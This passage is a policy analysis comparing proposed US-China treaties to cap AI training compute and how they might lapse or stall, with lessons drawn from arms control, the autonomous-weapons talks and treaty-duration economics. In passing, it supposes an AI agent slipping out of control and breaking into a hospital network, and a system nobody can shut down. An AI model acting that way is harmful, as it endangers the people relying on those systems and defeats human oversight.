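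Finke proposes limiting AI from the start and agreeing on the lifting conditions later. He borrows the idea of postponing a decision from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research in 1985 and adopted binding controls two years later. He reverses the order because he thinks AI moves too fast for the limits to come second. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The conditions would need the parties' approval, because conditions imposed by the organisation might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others. If the parties can't agree by the end of year five, the agreement ends unless they extend it by two years.

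Any party could also leave earlier, after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. With a twelve-month notice period, like MIRI's, members might still have to obey the ceiling long after the outsider's data centre opened. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

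### If the parties agree on nothing

Under this design, the limits lapse if the parties accept neither the proposed conditions nor an extension. This is the most important case, and it favours the government that least minds losing the limits, both in year five and in the negotiations before it.

Suppose one government is cautious and the other impatient, and they value the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented.

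| Outcome | Cautious government | Impatient government |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lifting conditions | 10 | 3 |
| Lenient lifting conditions | 4 | 7 |
| Limits lapse | 0 | 5 |
| Limits stay | 8 | 1 |

Under Finke's rule, the agreement expires if the governments can't agree on conditions. The impatient government rejects strict conditions, because it gets 3 from them and 5 from letting the agreement expire. The cautious government must then choose between lenient conditions and no agreement, so it accepts lenient ones. If the limits instead stayed in force until the parties agreed, as in MIRI's draft, the cautious government would reject lenient conditions, because it gets 4 from them and 8 from keeping the limits. The impatient government would then accept strict conditions, because it gets 3 from them and only 1 from keeping the limits. Both governments have the same preferences in each case,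 so the difference in outcome is due only to what happens when they don't agree.

A two-year extension does little to change this. The impatient government has to consent to it, and will do so only if it expects a better offer or needs more time to prepare for the race. Finke warns that developers who are confident the agreement will end could spend the intervening years preparing. This is a serious problem because his ceiling applies to training runs, not to the number of chips a country may own. If a country's stock of chips doubled every six months, as in Gan's illustration, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. That pace seems implausible for so long, but even doubling once a year would make the stock 32 times as large. The government that has built up the most chips has the most to gain from a lapse, and it can cause one by withholding its consent.

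Expiry would also remove the ceiling all at once. Finke would prefer gradual increases, so that developers and regulators could learn something at each level, but these would happen only if the parties agreed on conditions.

These risks may be worth accepting, because a state that can't switch off its rival's chips can do little to hold the rival to a treaty the rival has come to hate. A government with no lawful way out may cheat, and a hidden data centre in year four could be more dangerous than an open exit in year five. Finke accordingly ranks sovereignty above verifiability. He also suggests that the consent of a designated group of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase. That would help against a minor holdout but not against the United States or China, because limits that did not bind both would achieve little.

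The parties might also agree on conditions in year five and then never meet them, perhaps because alignment turns out to be harder than expected. Finke does not specify what happens then. The natural reading is that the ceiling would stay in place, though a party could withdraw on four months' notice. Accepting conditions would therefore change the treaty's default from expiring to keeping the ceiling. This would give an impatient government another reason to insist on an easy condition or none, since accepting a demanding one would remove the expiry date and might make the ceiling permanent.

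### Plan A: preparing for a collapse

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed story about the next decade and a half. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its message is that people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

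The deal depends on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors would watch the factories and trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, write that there would be no global regulator and that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked.

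Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A allows AI development to continue for much of the period and the stock of chips to grow. It favours progress from more computing over progress from better algorithms, because inspectors can guard a data centre, but an algorithm can leak to a secret project. More chips would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

The fallback depends on where new data centres are built. American ones would go to Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones to Canada, within easy reach of the United States. Neither country could defend its chips there, but each could destroy its own before the other captured them. If the deal failed, both would lose this computing power and go back to reserve stocks of chips. They would have agreed on the size of these reserves beforehand, so that both had less computing power than before the deal but in roughly the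 same proportions.

Legally, this is a lapse, but unlike in Finke's version, the states would not return to the race with everything they had built in the meantime. MIRI's withdrawal article has a similar aim, but a departing state would have to send its chips abroad after deciding to leave, whereas under Plan A they would already be there.

### How likely the authors think a collapse is

*AI 2040* puts the chance that the deal would break down or seriously decline within ten years at about 50%. Friedman's critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the more exact figure of 48%. One of the *AI 2040* authors also sees a chance of around 20% that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the parties to act. These figures are judgments, because no one has ever run a treaty like this and there is no record of failures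 to count. The second digit in 48% therefore means very little. The estimates are still useful, since Scher and colleagues say only that success is hard to predict.

If an agreement to halt AI development had an even chance of surviving each decade, it would have one chance in eight of lasting thirty years. One of Plan A's authors uses the danger of breakdown as an argument against a full stop to AI development, which the scenario calls Plan S. But the risk may not stay constant, since a treaty may be most fragile at the start. Governments that had agreed to stop completely would also presumably be more frightened, and so more committed, than governments that had agreed to slow down. In the discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

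The author who gave the 20% figure has also estimated the chance of a very good future under different policies. It is 95% if the world carries out a ten-year version of Plan A well, 50% under a crude ten-year cap on computing, and 20% with no slowdown. But the project itself estimates that the ten years are only about as likely as not to go well. If a collapse left the world where it would have been without a slowdown, the combined chance would be about 58%, halfway between 95% and 20%. That is still slightly higher than under the crude cap, though the cap could break down too.

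However, the calculation may be too favorable to Plan A, because the extra chips could leave the world worse off after a collapse than if no one had slowed down. Plan A acknowledges this and says it makes preparing for a breakdown essential. One participant in the discussion preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Article VI of MIRI's draft contains a milder restriction, allowing the Executive Council to cap yearly chip production so that a state that left would need longer to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think inspectors can monitor the chips, which have many safe uses.

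Much therefore depends on whether the destruction of AI chips in Plan A would work, which its critics doubt. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the scenario, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where each side can see on radar whether missiles are coming. Under Plan A, governments would rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also start the destruction for another reason, such as gaining an advantage over its rival. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, China would be relatively stronger after both lost them.

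Friedman adds that nuclear forces deter because enough of them would survive a first strike, whereas these data centres would be easy to destroy. In a crisis or a false alarm, each government would be tempted to attack first. According to the proposal, an attacker would gain nothing, because the owner would destroy the chips before losing control of them. That is a good answer to the risk of a government trying to steal the chips, but it does not address an attack meant to leave a rival with fewer of them.

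### If alignment is still unsolved in 2040

In Plan A's story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but a real deal would need a rule for what to do if nobody knew how to control it by then. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, bargaining between governments is Plan A's only procedure for such decisions, short of destroying the data centres. The review quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company comes close to an AI system that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve, but US regulators want a ban. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they shout at and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

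The same process would presumably decide what happened in 2040. Governments would keep waiting if enough powerful ones still thought superintelligence unsafe, but if they had lost patience, they would build it, whatever the state of the science. One co-author suggests that evidence collected during a slowdown could help the world move to a more stable halt if alignment proved intractable. It might, but governments would have to choose the halt at the time, and those that wanted to go ahead would have no duty to accept it. Under MIRI's draft, the ceiling would stay in place if governments disagreed about going ahead.

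One of Plan A's authors replied to the review that the group had debated how much structure to impose. He invited the reviewer to propose something better, and argued that even loose bargaining would improve on the present because everyone would know what everyone else was building. The reviewer answered that the lack of structure would deter governments from signing, since they would be giving a rival power over a large part of their economies without knowing how ordinary disputes would be settled. The reviewer seems right, because Plan A is very specific about the last resort but vague about the many disputes that would come before it.

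### Who has to agree at home

Friedman's more basic objection is that Plan A treats each country as a single decision-maker. In the scenario, an alarmed American president quickly makes the AI companies comply, reorganises the data centres and commits the country for a decade. But private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls federal spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The plan also expects China's government to be unusually open, though it has little experience of submitting to independent audits. Canada and Mongolia would have their own demands, as would Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have leverage over the supply of chips and chipmaking machines.

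The authors concede much of this in advance. According to Friedman, their individual estimates of the plan's chance of happening range from 3% to 15%. He credits them with honesty, but objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. The objection also applies to the other proposals. MIRI's draft would need American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's data centres for decades, through many changes of leadership. The five-year term in Finke's proposal would outlast any single American presidential term, and the government voting on an extension might have campaigned against the agreement.

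Friedman also thinks that verification can show whether a country is keeping its promises but can't give it a reason to continue. He would begin with narrow duties, limited inspections, concessions that governments can take back, outside help with disputes, notice periods for withdrawal, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. A deal on the scale of Plan A would be a distant possibility. His proposal is probably closer to what the United States and China could sign today, but it returns to the step-by-step approach of the roadmaps. He does not say what should happen if the two countries never get past the first step.

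## What happens when talks continue with no deadline?

When governments take the first step and never agree on the second, they usually keep meeting. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN-backed treaty since 2014 and still have no binding rule specific to these weapons. The US-China dialogue on AI is a few months old, but neither government has said publicly what the talks should lead to, or by when. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has still not entered into force thirty years later, although much of what its drafters wanted has happened anyway.

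### How a stall keeps going

A stall starts with a government that is content with things as they are. If the talks run by consensus, that government can block progress by withholding its agreement, without having to persuade anyone or break a promise. With an open-ended mandate, there is also no date on which the talks would count as a failure. The government seldom wants to end them, since attending takes little effort and walking out would draw criticism. When the mandate comes up for renewal, it accepts another year of talks and refuses anything more.

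The governments that want limits also have sensible reasons to renew the talks. Suppose one of them values limits at 10 units, puts the burden of another year of talks at 0.1 units, and sees a 5% chance that the year will produce limits. The expected benefit of the year is 0.5 units, five times the burden, and the calculation is the same the next year. After thirteen such years, there is still a 51% chance that no limits exist. Each renewal was reasonable on its own, so the mistake, if there was one, was putting off something better, such as a treaty among the states that were already willing.

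Delay does more harm if the technology improves during the talks. Suppose an unregulated technology does 1 unit of expected harm a year. Five years of talks then allow 5 units of harm. If the harm doubles every year, the same five years allow 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, more than half of it in the fifth year. Renewing the mandate takes no more effort in that year than before. The doubling is only an illustration, but Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a compute limit set two years later would have to be nine times lower to stop the same systems.

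Delay gives negotiators time to learn what they need to regulate, and engineers may build better inspection tools. But the AI chips that inspectors would have to find are spreading at the same time, so it is hard to say whether the benefits of delay outweigh the harm.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

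Experts first met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 the parties set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, which they have reconvened every year since. Its task has grown slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" (CCW, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). They did not ask it to write the instrument itself until 2026, ten years after they created the group.

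The 2023 mandate set a soft deadline, encouraging the group to finish before the end of 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its report in September 2026, and missing the date had no consequences for anyone. In 2025 the parties scheduled the next year's sessions at a meeting that lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

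Meanwhile, support for binding rules kept growing. Forty-two countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. If the CCW also decided by majority, that level of support would have settled the matter. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) had already described its expert group as under "minority rule".

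The parties made their decision at a review conference in Geneva that was due to end on 20 November 2026 but ran into the next day. The fullest account is a Japanese newspaper article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The delegates could not agree even on an agenda or rules of procedure, but they did agree on a new mandate that drew on each side's proposals.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Due | Meeting days |
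|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A text whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted mandate does not include the word "negotiate". The experts have twenty days over two years to produce their text. The seven countries had wanted more days than that for 2027 alone. The experts must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. Because that recommendation requires consensus, a government that refused a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding recommendation in 2028.

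The United States said it preferred a non-binding text because states could put it into practice at once, without waiting for ratifications, and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. Those would be good reasons to start with a non-binding text and move to a treaty later, but the US five-year plan included no second stage.

### If the two years run out

The mandate, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, sets no consequence for failure. If the experts can't agree on a report, the 2028 meeting of the parties will have no recommendation to consider. The parties can then renew the mandate, if none of them objects, or let it lapse, to use the term for treaties. A lapse would affect armies no differently from a stall, because the talks have not created any duties for them. The laws of war would still apply to autonomous weapons as they do now.

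Another renewal seems the most likely outcome, and the next review conference, in 2031, would be a natural date for it. A ten-day round of meetings costs an estimated $348,700, or less than $3,000 per party if split equally. Governments also pay for their own delegates, but these sums are too small for any finance ministry to force a decision.

An outside deadline has not helped either. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but neither had the power to make governments meet that date.

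The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as frustrated governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. Their absence is the main argument for staying with consensus. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without those countries would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons. The counterargument is that a treaty among willing states can still make a weapon disreputable and harder to buy, and that the three absent powers have shown no sign of accepting binding rules inside the CCW either.

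After thirteen years of talks, the parties endorsed a set of elements at the review conference. These call for responsible human command, limits on the type of target and on the area and duration of an attack, and a way to switch a weapon off where feasible. They also state that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC complains that the elements mostly restate general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support, but the final text does not include it.

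Acting early has worked under the same convention. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, so no government had to give up a weapon it relied on. The chance to act that early on autonomous weapons may be disappearing. Activists say that armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though ABC News adds that their use is not yet widespread.

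### The US-China dialogue

The US-China talks are much newer, and the two governments have promised less in them. They held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but no second round under the Biden administration. Talks resumed in September 2026 with a session inside the two countries' regular trade consultations, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as the first under that arrangement. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to meet again by November.

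They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz noted at the time that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. By 17 November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into an American hospital network, an official in Beijing would have to decide whether that was serious enough to report, and might well wait for instructions.

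It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks, but it doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the summit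 as the round.

The summit's main result on AI was a spoken understanding about military use. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes it first as a rule that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then as a rule that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow it if a person had ordered the operation. The two governments would have had to choose between these rules if they had put the understanding in writing.

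BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent lists any, so the report probably refers to the understanding on military use or to an intention to set guardrails, and it would be unwise to count it as a limit.

No published statement from either summit includes a next phase, a condition for reaching one or a deadline for agreeing on limits. The only date in the September announcements was for the next meeting. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which might include AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Rubio expected AI to come up.

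The two governments never said they had a roadmap, so it would be unfair to say that one has failed after three months. But the talks could stall, because each government can veto any next step, both can easily agree to another meeting, and Washington, at least, is content with the present state. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Three days before that meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

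### Thirty years of waiting for a test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 but enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. At the end of 2025, nine of those ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. This is an entry-into-force rule rather than a phase condition, but it has the same effect as a consensus rule because each of the nine states can keep the treaty from entering into force.

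The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty includes a mild fallback in case its entry into force was delayed. If it was not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified it could hold a conference on how to speed up the process. They have met roughly every two years since 1999, and the treaty is still not in force. An AI roadmap could include a similar clause, but on this record it would not end a stall.

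Even so, much of the treaty works. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission without waiting for the missing ratifications, and it has built more than 300 of the 337 stations and laboratories that the treaty provides for. This network monitors underground shocks, underwater sounds, very low-frequency sound in the air and airborne radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and about ten in the three decades after, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

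The treaty had advantages that the AI talks lack. Its text was finished, so states knew exactly what they were asked to respect, and the commission had its own staff and a budget of more than $100 million a year. More importantly, the main nuclear powers gave up fairly little by stopping. The United States had already carried out about a thousand tests and could maintain its warheads with data from those tests and computer simulations. An AI company that stopped large training runs would give up one of its main ways of making progress. A norm against such runs would therefore be much harder to maintain than the norm against testing, and goodwill alone probably would not preserve it for decades.

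The monitoring is easier to copy. A small international staff could start registering large data centres and testing ways to detect training runs while governments were still arguing about a ceiling. The staff would build up records during that time, even if the argument lasted ten years.

Some of the treaty's achievements are also less secure than they look. Inspectors may visit a suspected test site only after the treaty enters into force. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the resumption of nuclear weapons testing. His energy secretary soon said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion, but the treaty could not have stopped an explosive test. As a signatory, the United States has a duty under general treaty law not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but a signatory can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to ratify.

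### Do the talks replace limits?

Defenders of open-ended talks can point to benefits that do not depend on any later phase. If an AI system attacked a power grid, each government would need to know within hours whether the other had ordered it, and a working incident channel could help them find out. Regular meetings also let officials learn who on the other side understands the subject. They can give negotiators a common vocabulary too, which takes longer to develop than people might expect. The experts in Geneva now have an agreed description of the weapons they are discussing, while the United States and China have so far agreed only on a name, "super intelligence". Trump said that he and Xi had discussed it in Shenzhen without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance.

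Critics of the Geneva talks think such benefits have become an excuse. Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International, called the new mandate "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Reaching Critical Will had argued about the 2023 mandate that, after ten years of discussion, only a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty would count as meaningful progress. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws was milder, calling the 2026 outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

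Whether talks replace limits depends on what the participants would do without the talks. On autonomous weapons, 163 states have voted for negotiations and could hold them elsewhere, without the five that voted against, but they keep returning to a forum where a single objection can stop them. The charge that talks replace limits is persuasive in this case, at least for the states that would sign a treaty without the great powers. It is much weaker against the US-China dialogue. No group of other countries could limit the two leading AI powers, and a president who opposes guardrails would not sign a treaty just because his officials had stopped meeting their Chinese counterparts. Ending the dialogue would close the incident channel without bringing limits any closer.

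That could change if a later president were ready to accept limits. Officials on either side would then find it comfortable to refer the question to an established dialogue with no deadline.

### If the deal comes in a crisis

Some people doubt that phases matter at all, because they think governments accept serious limits only when frightened. They expect leaders to write the real agreement on AI in weeks, after a disaster or a near miss. The history of nuclear testing gives this some support. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 without success. Then, in October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. They agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963 and signed a partial test ban that August, after less than two weeks of final negotiations.

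The details give less support to simply waiting. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the diplomats who completed the treaty knew from years of argument what the other side could accept. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides had never agreed on how to inspect for them. The crisis made the leaders willing to sign, but they could sign only what their officials already knew how to verify, and the superpowers kept testing underground for almost thirty years.

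A crisis over AI might also be a poor time to negotiate. It could unfold faster than diplomats can travel, and each government might blame the other and speed up its own programme. If the crisis were caused by a system that nobody could shut down, an agreement would come too late to help.

Still, the two views can be combined. If limits are likely to be adopted in a hurry, the talks beforehand should produce a draft text, inspection methods that both sides have tried out, and a rule that senior officials meet within days of a serious incident. The published agenda of the US-China dialogue covers testing before release, human control and the incident channel, but it doesn't include a way for each country to check what the other's chips are doing. If a crisis came in 2027, Trump and Xi could promise each other a pause by phone, but neither would have an agreed way to find out whether the other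 was keeping it.

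## What happens when limits lapse or loosen on a set date?

States sometimes keep observing a limit after it lapses, but only as long as each wants to. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for years after their first agreement on nuclear missiles ran out in 1977. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons ended in February 2026, and by late November the two governments had promised to talk but had not agreed on new limits. Other treaties keep a limit in force but loosen it on a set date unless a particular event happens first, so a state that can prevent that event can influence whether the limit loosens.

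### Why states agree to an end date

About half of international security treaties have a limited term, and the average term is five years, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of how the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent. The figures come from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. Her *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how those gains will be shared. They learn this only by living under the agreement, so they limit its duration and plan to renegotiate.

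Suppose a limit is worth 6 units a year to two states together, but one might gain 9 while the other loses 3, and neither knows which it will be. Under a permanent treaty, the unlucky state loses 60 units over twenty years. If the treaty ends after five years, the loss stops at 15, and the two can then negotiate an even split. Each state expects 3 units a year either way, so a government that didn't mind risk would sign either treaty, while a cautious one might sign only the shorter. Koremenos later tested this idea on a random sample of agreements. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she finds that states use fixed terms more when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more, and less when fixed terms are burdensome.

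In her earlier model, a trial period is less useful if outside events, which she calls noise, make it hard to tell how the agreement itself is working. If a country's AI companies fell behind during a five-year compute limit, the cause might be the limit, export controls, or a clever rival. The high uncertainty about AI favours a short term, but there is also a great deal of noise, which makes a short term less informative.

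A short term can also make the first agreement easier to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon treats cooperation as bargaining over terms and then enforcing them. States that expect a deal to last have more to lose by cheating, but they also hold out longer for good terms because they will be bound by them for longer.

A treaty can have a fixed term without ending by default. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of Koremenos's cases, had an initial term of 25 years. After that, a conference had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods, with no option to end it. In 1995 the parties chose the indefinite extension.

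### Investing for the day after

An end date limits the damage from a bad agreement, but it also means everyone knows when to be ready for what comes next. In *Climate Contracts*, the economist Harstad (2012) studies countries that can agree on emission caps but not on how much each will invest in green technology. He finds that they invest too little when the agreement is short or close to expiry.

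The reason is that a country that has built many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation the others ask it for the deepest cuts. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) cites an example from 2008, when leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already used more renewable energy.

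He also gives a simple formula for the effect. Let k be the cost of a unit of green technology, q the share of it that survives to the next period, δ the weight a country gives to that period, and n the number of countries. If the next period's caps are already fixed, a country invests until the benefit of another unit falls to (1 − δq)k. This effective cost is below k because whatever survives saves money later. In the last period before new talks, the country stops earlier, when the benefit falls to (1 − δq/n)k, because all n countries will share the later saving through the next bargain. With two countries and δq = 0.8, the approaching end of the agreement triples the effective cost from 0.2k to 0.6k.

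If the technology is expensive and lasts a long time, a series of short treaties can leave every country worse off than having no treaty. Harstad therefore favours long commitments, with caps that tighten towards the end. He thinks it would be even better if the old caps stayed in force until the parties agreed on new ones. He points out in the Belfer Center's *Designing Climate Treaties* (2015) that governments already do this with trade agreements, which seldom have expiry dates but are often renegotiated. The argument for a shorter term is that nobody knows what the right cap will be decades from now. In his model, the best term gets shorter as the future becomes more uncertain and longer as the hold-up problem gets worse.

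Short terms can help draw in reluctant countries. In standard models of climate treaties, no more than three countries take part, because the rest do better by letting the members cut emissions for them. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) shows how the group could be much larger. If every expected member joins, the group signs a long treaty. If one stays out, the others sign a short one, hoping it will join next time, and invest little in green technology in the meantime. This also hurts the absent country, which gives it a reason to join at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formulas allow up to 21 members if green technology and energy savings become costlier at the same rate, but only four if technology becomes costlier twice as fast.

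### Which assumptions hold for AI

The central assumption of Harstad's model is that a treaty limits an activity but not the investment behind it. That fits a cap on training runs that leaves governments free to buy chips. It fits MIRI's draft less well, because that draft also restricts chips and the factories that make them. If the treaty in Harstad's model lapses, countries return to uncontrolled emissions, which closely parallels a return to the AI race.

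The relevant investments in AI differ from those in Harstad's climate model. Green technology makes an emissions cap easier to live with, and the nearest equivalents in AI are safety research and ways to get more use out of small models. A government that was comfortable under a compute limit could expect its rival to ask for a lower one, so it might hold back on both. This effect is probably modest, since companies want reliable and cheap models anyway. Chips are a larger problem, and Harstad's model leaves out this kind of investment. They become more valuable if the limit lapses, and a government with plenty of them has less to fear from failed talks. Countries in the climate model invest too little in green technology before the end date, but under a compute limit they would also buy too many chips, which is dangerous.

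Harstad assumes that countries are identical and, in this part of his work, that they comply. Neither assumption fits the United States and China, which are unequal in AI and distrust each other. In his model, greenhouse gases also build up gradually, so a few years without a treaty do limited harm. If developers built superintelligence in the first year after limits on AI lapsed, they might do harm that no later treaty could undo.

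The argument about participation is harder to apply to AI. A compute limit depends mainly on two countries, and a group without either would achieve little however many others joined. Harstad also cites work by Eichner and Kollenbach in which short treaties cause no hold-up problem, so the group is small again. This can happen if countries have time to build useful technology between negotiating the treaty and having to comply with it. AI may be such a case, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months.

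### SALT I: restraint after expiry

The 1972 Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles, though it allowed some old launchers to be replaced with new ones on submarines. It took effect that October and was to last five years unless the two countries replaced it sooner. They were still negotiating a successor in September 1977, when each government announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the expiring limits as long as the other showed similar restraint.

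The successor, SALT II, never entered into force because the United States did not ratify it, but both countries also broadly kept to its limits until 1986. That year, President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, and the country exceeded one of them in November.

The limits probably survived mainly because delay suited both governments, which gave up fairly little by observing them. The United States did not much want more launchers, and the Soviet Union kept its lead in their number. Both could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. They could also compete in other ways, since the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and both were fitting several to each missile.

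In 1972, American negotiators stated that if the United States and the Soviet Union reached no fuller arms agreement within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union had not agreed to this, and the United States did not act on it when the five years ran out. A threat like this is weaker than a default that binds every party, because the party that made it can drop it at will.

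### New START since February 2026

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its term was ten years, and it could be extended once, by up to five years. The two presidents agreed to extend it two days before the 2021 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty allowed no further extension.

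In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for another year. Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States argued that a better treaty should cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part in disarmament talks at this stage.

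American officials also argued that there was little left to save. In a defence of the decision, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) quotes Secretary of State Rubio as saying that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. Russia had indeed stopped the data exchanges and notifications. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites State Department reports that Russia did not exceed the warhead limit on a large scale, though it may have exceeded it slightly in 2024.

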